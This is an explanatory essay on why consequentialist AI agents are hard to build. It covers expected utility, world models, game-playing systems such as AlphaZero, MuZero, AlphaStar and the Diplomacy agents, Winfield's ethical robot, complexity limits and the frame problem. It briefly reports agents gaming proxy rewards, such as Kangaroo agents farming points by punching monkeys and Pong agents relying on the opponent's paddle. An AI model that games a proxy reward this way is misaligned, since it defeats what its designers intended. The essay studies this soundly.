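# Why consequentialist AI agents are hard to build: prediction, trial and error, and the valuing of outcomes

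## What is a consequentialist agent, and what does it need?

A consequentialist agent is a machine that chooses actions by the results it predicts they will have. Such agents are appealing because a user could specify a result and leave the means to the machine. A chess program, for example, tries a move on an internal board, follows the possible replies some moves ahead, and plays the move that leads to the best positions. Outside games and a few other orderly domains, these agents are much harder to build, mostly because of the knowledge they need to choose an action.

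Consequentialism has a different meaning in moral philosophy, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties, such as whether an act is right, depend only on consequences. A consequentialist agent in the engineering sense doesn't need to hold any moral view. It can be good or bad, since a machine that chooses its actions in order to hurt people also chooses them by their results.

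Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a person who goes to the airport only because they want to be in Oxford later. According to the article, a system that works like this predicts, or at least guesses, the outcomes of different actions or policies (a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation). It also has some way to rank outcomes from worst to best. It searches for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and outputs those actions. The search can also run backwards from the desired outcome, finding what would bring about each step until it reaches something the agent can do now.

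How hard it is to predict an action's outcome depends a great deal on where the agent acts. Chess is a closed environment, where the rules fix the possible positions and legal moves, and nothing off the board affects the result. In an open environment, other people, new situations or factors that nobody listed can change what an action leads to. Arbital describes a chain from a chess move to a won game, a won tournament, prize money, a rented car and a drive to the supermarket for milk. A chess program handles the first link, from the move to the won game, while the later links depend on sponsors, banks and traffic. The program's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it considers when choosing a move, extends no further than the end of the game.

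### From a ranking to a formula

An agent can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, and then a bare ranking of outcomes does not settle what it should do. It also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, so that it can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average. In symbols:

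$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

*A* is the set of actions open to the agent, and *O* is the set of possible outcomes. *P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and *U(o)*, the utility of *o*, is a number that measures how good *o* is. The expected utility of *a* is the sum (Σ) of *P(o | a)* times *U(o)* over all outcomes. The agent chooses *a\**, the action in *A* with the highest expected utility (arg max).

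The encyclopedia's example is a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Say that staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three numbers to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is exactly as before, but taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the advice flips. So a designer who knows only which outcomes people prefer to which does not yet know enough to fill in *U*. (There is some slack. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes the choice.)

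Most machines act many times in a row, so designers replace the single action with a policy. They usually build *U* from a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or step. The value of a whole attempt is the sum of its rewards up to the horizon. In the video game Pong, for instance, the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, says the designer is responsible for both the utility function and how the machine calculates consequences.

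### Predicting and trying

The agent can get *P* in two ways. One is to compute it with a world model, the part of the agent that predicts what follows from an action. A programmer can write the world model, or it can be learned from data. Using it to compare actions before doing any of them is called planning. The other way is to carry out the action and observe what happens. One complete attempt, from the start to the judged result, is called a run (also a trial, episode or rollout). Before the next run, somebody or something has to reset the environment to its starting state.

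Trying replaces probabilities with counting. If the walker leaves the umbrella at home on *n* days that are alike, and the outcomes are *o₁* to *oₙ*, then the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U(o_i)$$

comes closer and closer to the expected utility of leaving it, and nobody ever has to write down the chance of rain. But *U* is still in the expression. After a hundred walks the walker knows how often leaving the umbrella means getting wet. How bad it is to be wet, compared with carrying an umbrella about, has to come from somewhere else.

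Such an agent has to predict outcomes, learn by trial and error, and value outcomes correctly, and all three are difficult. To plan, it needs a reliable world model. The essay *Where do you get your capabilities from* describes the need for a good map of what different choices lead to as perhaps the most significant challenge for this way of acting. Trial and error requires runs that take time and money and sometimes do damage that a reset can't undo. Even in Pong, where a run takes almost no time or money, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a player moving at random needs about 2,200 steps on average to hit one winning shot.

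The remaining difficulty is valuing outcomes, and it arises whether the agent plans or uses trial and error. Delfosse and colleagues give an example from the Atari game Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, the mother kangaroo is trying to reach her joey on the top floor. But punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing to the joey, and agents trained on the score tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The score is a proxy reward, which means the reward function that the designers give the agent, as distinct from what they want.

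In practice, designs often combine prediction with trial and error. A learned world model depends on data from someone's earlier runs, and an agent can plan with its model, then correct the model using what actually happens. A combined design works with fewer runs or a less accurate model, but it still needs some runs, a model and *U*.

### Systems that only repeat what worked

Some systems produce results that look planned without predicting anything. Spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but natural selection did not foresee that a web would catch a fly. Over millions of years, DNA that built organisms that reproduced got copied, and the result resembles deliberate design. Arbital calls this "pseudoconsequentialist". The lack of foresight shows when the environment changes. When humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not promptly adjust, because it had favored genes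 that led to offspring in the ancestral environment.

A program that learns Pong by reinforcement learning can be in the same position. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by running it repeatedly and making whatever scored well more likely next time. The finished policy turns a picture of the screen into a paddle movement, and it can do this without predicting where the ball will go. As long as the game stays the same, we can loosely say the policy makes its moves because they will win.

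In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play, and found a correlation of 99.6%. A policy that follows the opponent's paddle therefore does about as well as one that watches the ball, and the score can't distinguish them. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, trained agents fell to the level of random play. The standard check, which maps the parts of the screen that matter to the agent, had not revealed this dependence because it highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent built without access to the opponent's position could play whether the opponent was visible or not.

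*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Its agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball. After about 6,000 training iterations they often won games with the full 21 points, but the researchers still judged them unsuitable for play against people. The researchers inferred the reliance on the paddle from how training went, whereas Delfosse and colleagues tested it by removing the paddle.

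Agents trained on other Atari games have the same problem as those trained on Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered a set of these games, mostly to make them easier, since a drop in score on a harder game would prove little. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped the cars. More than 120 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The agents, most of which had trained for 200 million frames, mostly got worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, although it was so strong on the original games that its average over a wider set of altered games stayed above the level of expert humans. These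 are fairly small networks, each trained on one game, but one that plays Freeway worse when the cars stop has not learned much about what the cars do.

These failures happen because the policy only repeats actions that worked in the past. When its environment changes, it has no world model to revise, so it needs more runs in the new environment. A planner can revise its world model and use it to work out new actions.

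Writers disagree about whether such systems count as consequentialist. *Where do you get your capabilities from* counts evolution (as a very inefficient case) and classical reinforcement learning as forms of consequentialism, because both select by results. A commenter under the essay found it surprising that an agent acting on pure reflex should qualify merely because pain and pleasure had shaped the reflex. Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the training process from the system it produces. The process selects by results, so it needs runs and a reward function and has the problems of both. The trained system may or may not predict anything. One participant in the online discussion *Context dependent consequentialism* points out that consequentialism is also a matter of degree, and that a system can be more consequentialist in some ways and less in others.

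### A robot with a consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a laboratory robot that looks ahead and is simple enough to analyze. The experiment used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a "hole" of 60 by 60 cm that existed only in software. One robot, A, had to reach a goal on the far side. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it was programmed to avoid collisions, so A could turn it aside by getting in its way.

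A's world model was a robot simulator, part of a mechanism called a consequence engine. Every half second, the engine took the robots' current positions and simulated how each of A's possible moves would turn out for A and for H. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate some 300 seconds of motion in each half second. That was enough to simulate about 30 moves for 10 seconds each, so A could choose from a 6 by 5 grid of points to drive to.

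The simulated results then needed scores. The authors explain the principle with a simplified case of four moves, in which 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole:

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | A collides with the human |
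| Stand still | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, A takes the move least dangerous for the human, which here is the collision. The real robot used a smoother version of this rule. It scored each grid point by adding a pull towards the goal to a stronger pull towards any robot in danger, and a layer of safety logic then accounted for the predicted danger to every robot.

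The simulator returns one result per move, so in the formula *P* is 1 for that result and 0 for all others, and the sum reduces to a single score. The danger scores are *U* with the sign reversed. A carries out all four of Arbital's steps. In every run, A avoided the hole when it was alone, and when one H was in the arena, it left its path, headed H off and then continued to its goal.

The next experiment added a second stand-in, H2, and started both stand-ins at equal distances from the hole. Winfield's own account (2014), also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed that A failed because it started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed to save either. Winfield calls this dithering. The successes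 were largely luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so A sometimes detected the danger to one of them slightly earlier, which broke the tie.

The failure involved both the valuing of outcomes and prediction. Saving H and saving H2 scored the same, or nearly so, and the engine was deliberately given no rule for choosing between them, because such a rule was considered a matter for ethics, not engineering. The tie alone need not have been fatal, since A could have picked either one and stuck to it. But the engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its last decision. Each simulation showed A completing a move that the real A might drop half a second later, so there was also an error in predicting A's own behaviour.

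The robot's choice also depends on the danger scores and the rule for comparing them, and the physics of the arena determines neither. A robot that minimised the sum of the table's two columns would also choose the collision, which totals 8, over the other moves, which total 10 or 20. If the score for a collision were 6 instead of 4, the rescue would total 12. That robot would then stand still and let the human fall, while one that followed the human-first rule would still step in. Winfield has also remarked, on the robotics site Robohub, that what counts as a "bad" outcome depends on what one is building. It may mean unsafe, unethical, or forbidden by an industrial standard.

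Prediction worked as well as it did because the experiment left out most of what makes prediction hard. The simulator was programmed with the layout of the arena, and a camera system supplied the robots' positions. The engine assumed that H would keep its heading and speed, which was nearly true, and updates every half second compensated for the error. By the paper's own account, A could not respond to changes in its environment. In this respect, a planner with a fixed world model is no better off than the Pong player. Winfield argues in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that consequences are the practical starting point for an ethical robot because a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build in duties or virtues. That argument is persuasive for an arena of this kind, but it depends on having the simulation.

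The design exists largely to avoid physical runs. To find out by trial and error which of 30 moves would save H, A would have had to make 30 attempts of up to ten seconds each, with a reset after every one, and most of the failures would have put a "human" in the hole. In the simulator, A could compare the same moves in half a second without harming H. The researchers still needed physical runs, because they discovered the dithering by putting real robots in the arena 33 times and studying the videos.

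Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, later wanted proof that such an engine chooses correctly, which no number of successful runs can give. They used model checking, which goes through every possible course of events. Because the physical arena has potentially infinitely many states, they rebuilt the task as a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the middle and two humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards it at every step. On the grid they proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They also proved, for each human, that if the robot detects the danger and has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. They could not prove that no human ever falls, since in some positions the hole lies between the robot and the human it would have to reach. These results are much firmer than 19 rescues in 33 attempts, and they were possible because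 the grid is a closed environment small enough to check completely.

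## Why do such agents succeed in chess, Go and formal proof?

A program could go through every possible course of events on the robot's 5 by 5 grid, but chess has far too many. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, puts the number of possible positions at about $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{71}$ for shogi, its Japanese relative. Programs nevertheless play both games far better than people do, so a huge number of possible situations does not by itself prevent a consequentialist agent from succeeding.

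Such agents succeed at board games partly because a board game is a closed environment, with fixed rules and a list of legal moves. The board shows the complete state of play, apart from a few facts about earlier moves that a program can easily record. In software, setting up a new game takes almost no computation. Each game ends with an undisputed final score (a win, a draw or a loss). In the expected-utility formula, the rules supply most of *P* and the final score supplies *U*.

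### AlphaZero and MuZero

A program needs more than the rules to play chess well. If each side has about 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means examining $30^6$, or 729 million, positions. At 70 million positions a second, that takes about ten seconds, but looking ten moves ahead takes more than three months. A chess program therefore has to judge unfinished games and ignore most possible moves. Older programs did both with formulas and shortcuts that experts had refined over decades.

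*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Its designers gave it little beyond the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and a value *v*. The value estimates the final score, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

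Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves for both sides until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The program uses the rules to work out what this position is, and its neural network estimates the position's value. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the true score instead. For each move along the path, the program then updates the average of the values found in simulations that included that move.

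At each position on the path, the program has to pick a move to follow. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write out the rule for AlphaZero's successor, which searches in much the same way. Slightly simplified, the program follows the move *a* with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

*Q(a)* is the average value found beyond the move so far, and *p(a)* is the network's probability for the move. *N(a)* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, *N* is the number that have tried any move from this position, and *c* is about 1.25. Suppose *N* is 100. Move A has had 80 simulations, with an average of 0.60 and a probability of 0.5, while move B has had only 4, with an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.2. A scores about 0.68 and B 1.05, so the next simulation tries B even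 though A has the higher average. B's bonus shrinks as its count rises, so B then gets more simulations only if its average stays high enough.

When the 800 simulations are over, AlphaZero picks its move at random, with chances in proportion to how often the search tried each one. (In matches it simply plays the move that the search tried most.) It plays both sides of the game this way to the end. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

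$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where *z* is the final score and *π(a)* is the share of simulations that went to move *a*. (There is also a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing.) The first part falls as the value estimate gets closer to the actual result. The other part falls as the network's probabilities get closer to the proportions that the search arrived at. Because the search has looked ahead, those proportions are usually a better guide than the network's first impression. Copying them improves the first impression, and the next search starts from there.

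AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second. It played 24 million games of shogi in twelve hours and 21 million of Go in 34. Training used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to update the network. AlphaZero then played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

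The rules do not determine what the opponent will do, and AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent plays as AlphaZero does. This is fairly safe in chess because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a move that works against the best reply will work at least as well against any other. AlphaZero therefore did not have to learn anything about how Stockfish or people play.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searches without a copy of the rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules in all three roles with a learned world model. One part turns the board into a set of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move and computes the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. A third computes move probabilities and a value from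 the hidden state. In training, the program compares these predictions, over five moves, with what happened in games it has played. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also let both programs search for up to ten seconds a move at Go, about a hundred times longer than in training, and MuZero did as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the true rules. MuZero set a new record on 57 Atari games, but longer searches helped much less there, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that errors in the learned model may be the reason. Such errors are a much bigger problem outside games.

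MuZero still learned from games played under the real rules, using software that supplied the legal moves in the current position, ended each game and scored it. MuZero could work out the rules because they were the same in every game and it could play as many games as it needed. Under those conditions, a designer can apparently build an agent without giving it the written rules.

### Hidden information and human partners

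StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, has fewer of the features that help agents succeed in chess. Two players gather resources and build armies in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. But each game still ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and developers can run as many copies of it as they can pay for.

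Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues' *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for this game. AlphaStar did not plan, because its designers wanted to avoid searching with an imperfect model. It first learned by imitation (training a system to do what people did) from 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong human players, which alone put it above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning came next. In ordinary self-play, a program can keep cycling through the same strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The designers therefore trained a league of twelve agents for 44 days, including some whose only role was to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once. The final version ranked above 99.8% of human players.

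In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues tested how much AlphaStar depended on the human games. It reached a rating of 1,540 with them and 149 without them, on a scale where a player that never acts has 0 and the easiest opponent that comes with the game has 418. AlphaZero had needed no human games. AlphaStar probably needed them because new strategies in StarCraft are hard to find by accident. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will do worse when it first builds aircraft, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the long, exact sequence of actions that makes aircraft effective.

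The researchers also got around the hidden information, though only during training, by letting the part of AlphaStar that estimated the chance of winning see both players' units. In one test, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. Trainers can reveal this kind of hidden information in a simulated game, but seldom anywhere else.

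In Diplomacy, the difficulty comes from the other players. Seven players compete for 34 "supply centers" on a map of Europe, and anyone who gets 18 wins. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version they may not talk. The rules are exact, the whole map is visible and the game can be replayed freely, so in these respects it is about as closed as chess. But players can make little progress alone, because one player's unit often needs another player's unit to support its attack, and the support fails unless the two orders match.

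Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021) trained an agent named DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules, DORA played 26 games against top human players. It won all 13 as Austria, the easier side, and averaged a score of 87% over both sides. They then trained DORA for the seven-player game and set one copy of an agent against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3%, or one seventh.

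| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| An agent trained like DORA, but starting from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA played well, as SearchBot's 1.1% shows, but it had learned one consistent way of playing that worked only among others who played the same way. Even two runs of the same training program produced incompatible agents. When two units attack together, for example, either one can lead while the other supports. Either choice is good if everyone expects it, but the rules and the score don't determine which one players expect.

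In a purely competitive two-player game, suitable self-play methods approach a strategy that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when a game involves cooperation, even with infinite computing power and memory. They add that an agent that learned to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not speak English.

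Their remedy was to bring the human games back. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had already trained an agent to imitate players from a collection of more than 150,000 games. The new agent, Diplodocus, looked for a policy *π* that does well on

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where *u* is the expected score, *τ* is a policy learned by imitating people, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far *π* departs from *τ*. The number *λ* sets the price of departing. Say that people choose order X 90% of the time and order Y 10%, while Y has an expected score 0.1 higher. The best compromise gives each order a probability proportional to $\tau e^{u/\lambda}$. With *λ* at 0.1, the agent plays Y about 23% of the time, and with *λ* at 0.01 it almost always does. Diplodocus used larger values of *λ* to predict the other players and a small one to choose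 its own orders. It thus expected others to play more or less like people, and looked for a strong answer to that.

In a tournament of 200 Diplomacy games with 62 human participants, each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in a rating of all participants. The designers had solved the problem for this game, but they needed a large record of how people play it.

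### Proof and decompilation

Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, gives mathematics something like a game board. A Lean proof starts from a precise statement, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step according to fixed rules. The result depends only on the text, and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement,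 and that the steps are valid. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files, done partly with a second, independently written kernel, found no errors.

People could hardly have checked the proof by reading it, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Mathematicians have also begun to wait for computer checks. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, covers two groups that announced results on the equations of fluid flow in September. One was OpenAI, which had translated its full solution into Lean. In the other, Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge, published three results and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

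Decompilation, which means recovering source code from a finished program, is closed in a similar way. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the code of commercial video games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. One reason AI agents do well at it, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), is that a computer can automatically check the rebuilt game against the original. An agent can guess, compile the code, compare and try again without a person judging the result.

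AI may succeed in these fields because they are closed. The best evidence comes from Diplomacy, where agents trained with the same method on the same map beat top human players in pure conflict but performed below average among partners with human habits. Closure could also help by letting a machine check an AI's ideas. An AI that produces many wrong ideas and a few right ones is much more useful when a machine can separate them automatically than when an expert has to read them all.

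But closure can only be part of the explanation. Lean was just as closed ten years ago, when no AI was proving famous conjectures with it, and chess was closed when computers played it badly. Machines succeeded later because they got better at coming up with good candidates. This matters even more in proof than in chess, because a mathematician doesn't choose from a list of moves but may introduce any definition or intermediate claim at any point, and a half-finished proof has no score. Human work also did a lot to guide the search for candidates, as it did with AlphaStar and Diplodocus. Torres cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. By contrast, most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

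Some of this pattern may be a selection effect, though it is hard to say how much. Successes in closed fields are easier to confirm, so they would dominate the news even if AI were equally good everywhere. If an AI gave brilliant advice on running a hospital, it would take years to find out, and people would argue about the result. The Diplomacy comparison doesn't have this problem, since both versions of the game had exact scores. The evidence suggests that closure makes it easy for an agent to find out whether it has succeeded, but does not supply good candidates for it to test.

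Even a perfect check covers only what somebody has written down. Experts had to examine Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass the kernel. Mathematicians also usually want to understand a proof, not just know that it is correct. Rubinstein has begun a readable account, which had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still rested on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. Similarly, a rebuilt game can match the original perfectly even if its source code is unpleasant to read.

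### Why a perfect model is not enough

An agent with a perfect world model could look up the exact outcome of any action, but it would still have to find the best action. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. A customer who likes both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may find them disgusting together, so the customer has to rate combinations, not just single ingredients. With *n* ingredients there are $2^n - 1$ possible salads, or 1,073,741,823 for 30 ingredients. Someone who could imagine one salad a second, and judge its taste perfectly, would need about 34 years to get through them all.

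Imagining combinations faster only postpones the problem. An agent that imagines a billion salads a second would need 13 days to go through every combination of 50 ingredients, and about 37 years for 60. Stenseke gives the latter figure as 37 billion years, which seems to be a slip. Actions combine in the same way as ingredients, because the value of one action often depends on what else the agent does.

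How bad this is depends on whether there are shortcuts. If any combination could taste of anything, there are none, because any salad the customer skipped might have been the best. Usually there is some structure, such as a short list of ingredients that clash, which a clever method may use to avoid most of the work. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. Stenseke classes the salad problem as NP-hard, which means at least as hard as everything in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no method can quickly solve every case of an NP-hard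 problem.

Many writers go further and take NP-hard problems to need exponential time, in which every added ingredient multiplies the work by some fixed factor. Stenseke too describes the running time of intractable problems as growing exponentially or faster. This never strictly followed, and it now has less behind it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time, and in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P versus NP is still open, so 3-SAT may well remain intractable. But there is a lot of room between tractable and exponential. The function $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, for example, eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. At *n* = 100 it is still only 1,024, while $2^{100}$ has 31 digits. (That is an illustration, and not the speed of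 the new method.)

All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that always gives the best answer, but they don't show how often a fast method can give a good one. For some hard problems, computer scientists have approximate methods guaranteed to come within a certain distance of the best answer. For others, people rely on experience. The customer, for example, can start with a few ingredients that go well together and ask whether one more would help. AlphaZero takes a similar approach, since its 800 simulations cover only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

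Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". If P and NP differ, this is true of machines that must find the best action in every situation. But it's a weak argument against a machine that only has to choose well most of the time, and we don't ask more than that of people.

An agent that is good enough for ordinary play can still fail badly against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat DORA, which had beaten top human players. The second program won 90.5% of their games. The cases that DORA handled badly were rare in ordinary play, but an opponent could steer the game towards them.

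An agent can also save work by remembering its earlier choices. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius simulated an environment with ten situations, each offering several actions with values from −40 to +40. One algorithm tried every action, then compared all the values again each time the situation came up. A faster one accepted any action with a positive value but got worse results. A third searched like the first but stored the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". It matched the first algorithm's results with a twentieth of the computation.

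The stored rules that seem to do better in this comparison came from trying every action and scoring what happened. They stay correct only while the situations and values stay the same, as with the Pong player that followed its opponent's paddle. Stenseke and Balkenius cite two analyses that disagree on whether following given rules is easier in general. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel found that a computer can check a plan against rules about acts or goals in time proportional to the plan's length, but that judging a plan by its total utility is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe to be harder than NP. An earlier analysis by Reynolds found that both approaches can take exponential time. The answer depends a good deal on how complicated the rules are.

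So far the agent has known what state it is in. Stenseke counts environments that the agent can observe only in part among the main sources of intractability. Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each of four steps. If it knows the starting state and the results of every action, it has to compare 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences. If it doesn't know the state but receives one of two signals after each action, its plan must include an action for every series of signals that might arrive. Each plan then contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decisions, so there are $2^{15}$ = 32,768 possible plans. With one more step, the number of sequences rises from 16 to 32, and the number of plans rises to more than two billion. Even an agent with a perfect world model faces this problem, because it can know what follows from each state without knowing which state it is in.

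## Why is it hard to predict the results of actions in an open environment?

A chess program can easily predict what a move will do because the rules determine it. An agent that runs errands or manages a business has no such rules. It faces four problems, and solving one often doesn't help with the others. It may lack a fact that matters. Small errors in its world model can add up over a long plan. Tiny differences in the starting situation can grow until they change the result completely. Finally, the agent is itself part of the world it has to predict.

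### Missing facts

Early AI researchers wrote world models in formal logic and found that they had to write down far more than they expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, one for an object's colour after somebody paints it and one for its position after somebody moves it. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A program with these two rules can prove that the object is in the garden, but it can't prove that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

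The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. Logicians call these rules frame axioms. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a model with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem.

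Researchers wanted to replace all these axioms with a single default, that everything stays as it was unless there is evidence of a change. With this default, we would conclude that the object's colour stayed the same when the robot moved it, but we would have to give up that conclusion if we learned that the robot had moved it into a pot of paint. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers eventually developed logics that do, and the encyclopedia considers the narrow, technical problem more or less solved.

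A broader version of the problem has proved much harder. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* tells a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in its memory but had not worked out that the bomb would come out with the battery. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is still making deductions, just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, has instructions to ignore irrelevant implications. Its bomb explodes while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of these implications to a list of things to ignore.

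R2D1 fails because it has to examine a fact before it can dismiss it. Its designers can't solve this by giving it a list of relevant facts, because relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now free if it is cleaning the cupboard. Many programs save a lot of work by updating only the facts that bear directly on their goal, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the program's record of where the spoon is will now be wrong.

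The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that anything could turn out to be relevant, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The best reply is that people often overlook consequences and still get by, so a machine needs only a tolerable sense of what matters. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to tell what matters from what doesn't. Both points seem right. The problem doesn't prove that machines can't act sensibly, but a designer still has to find a way to give them that sense of what matters.

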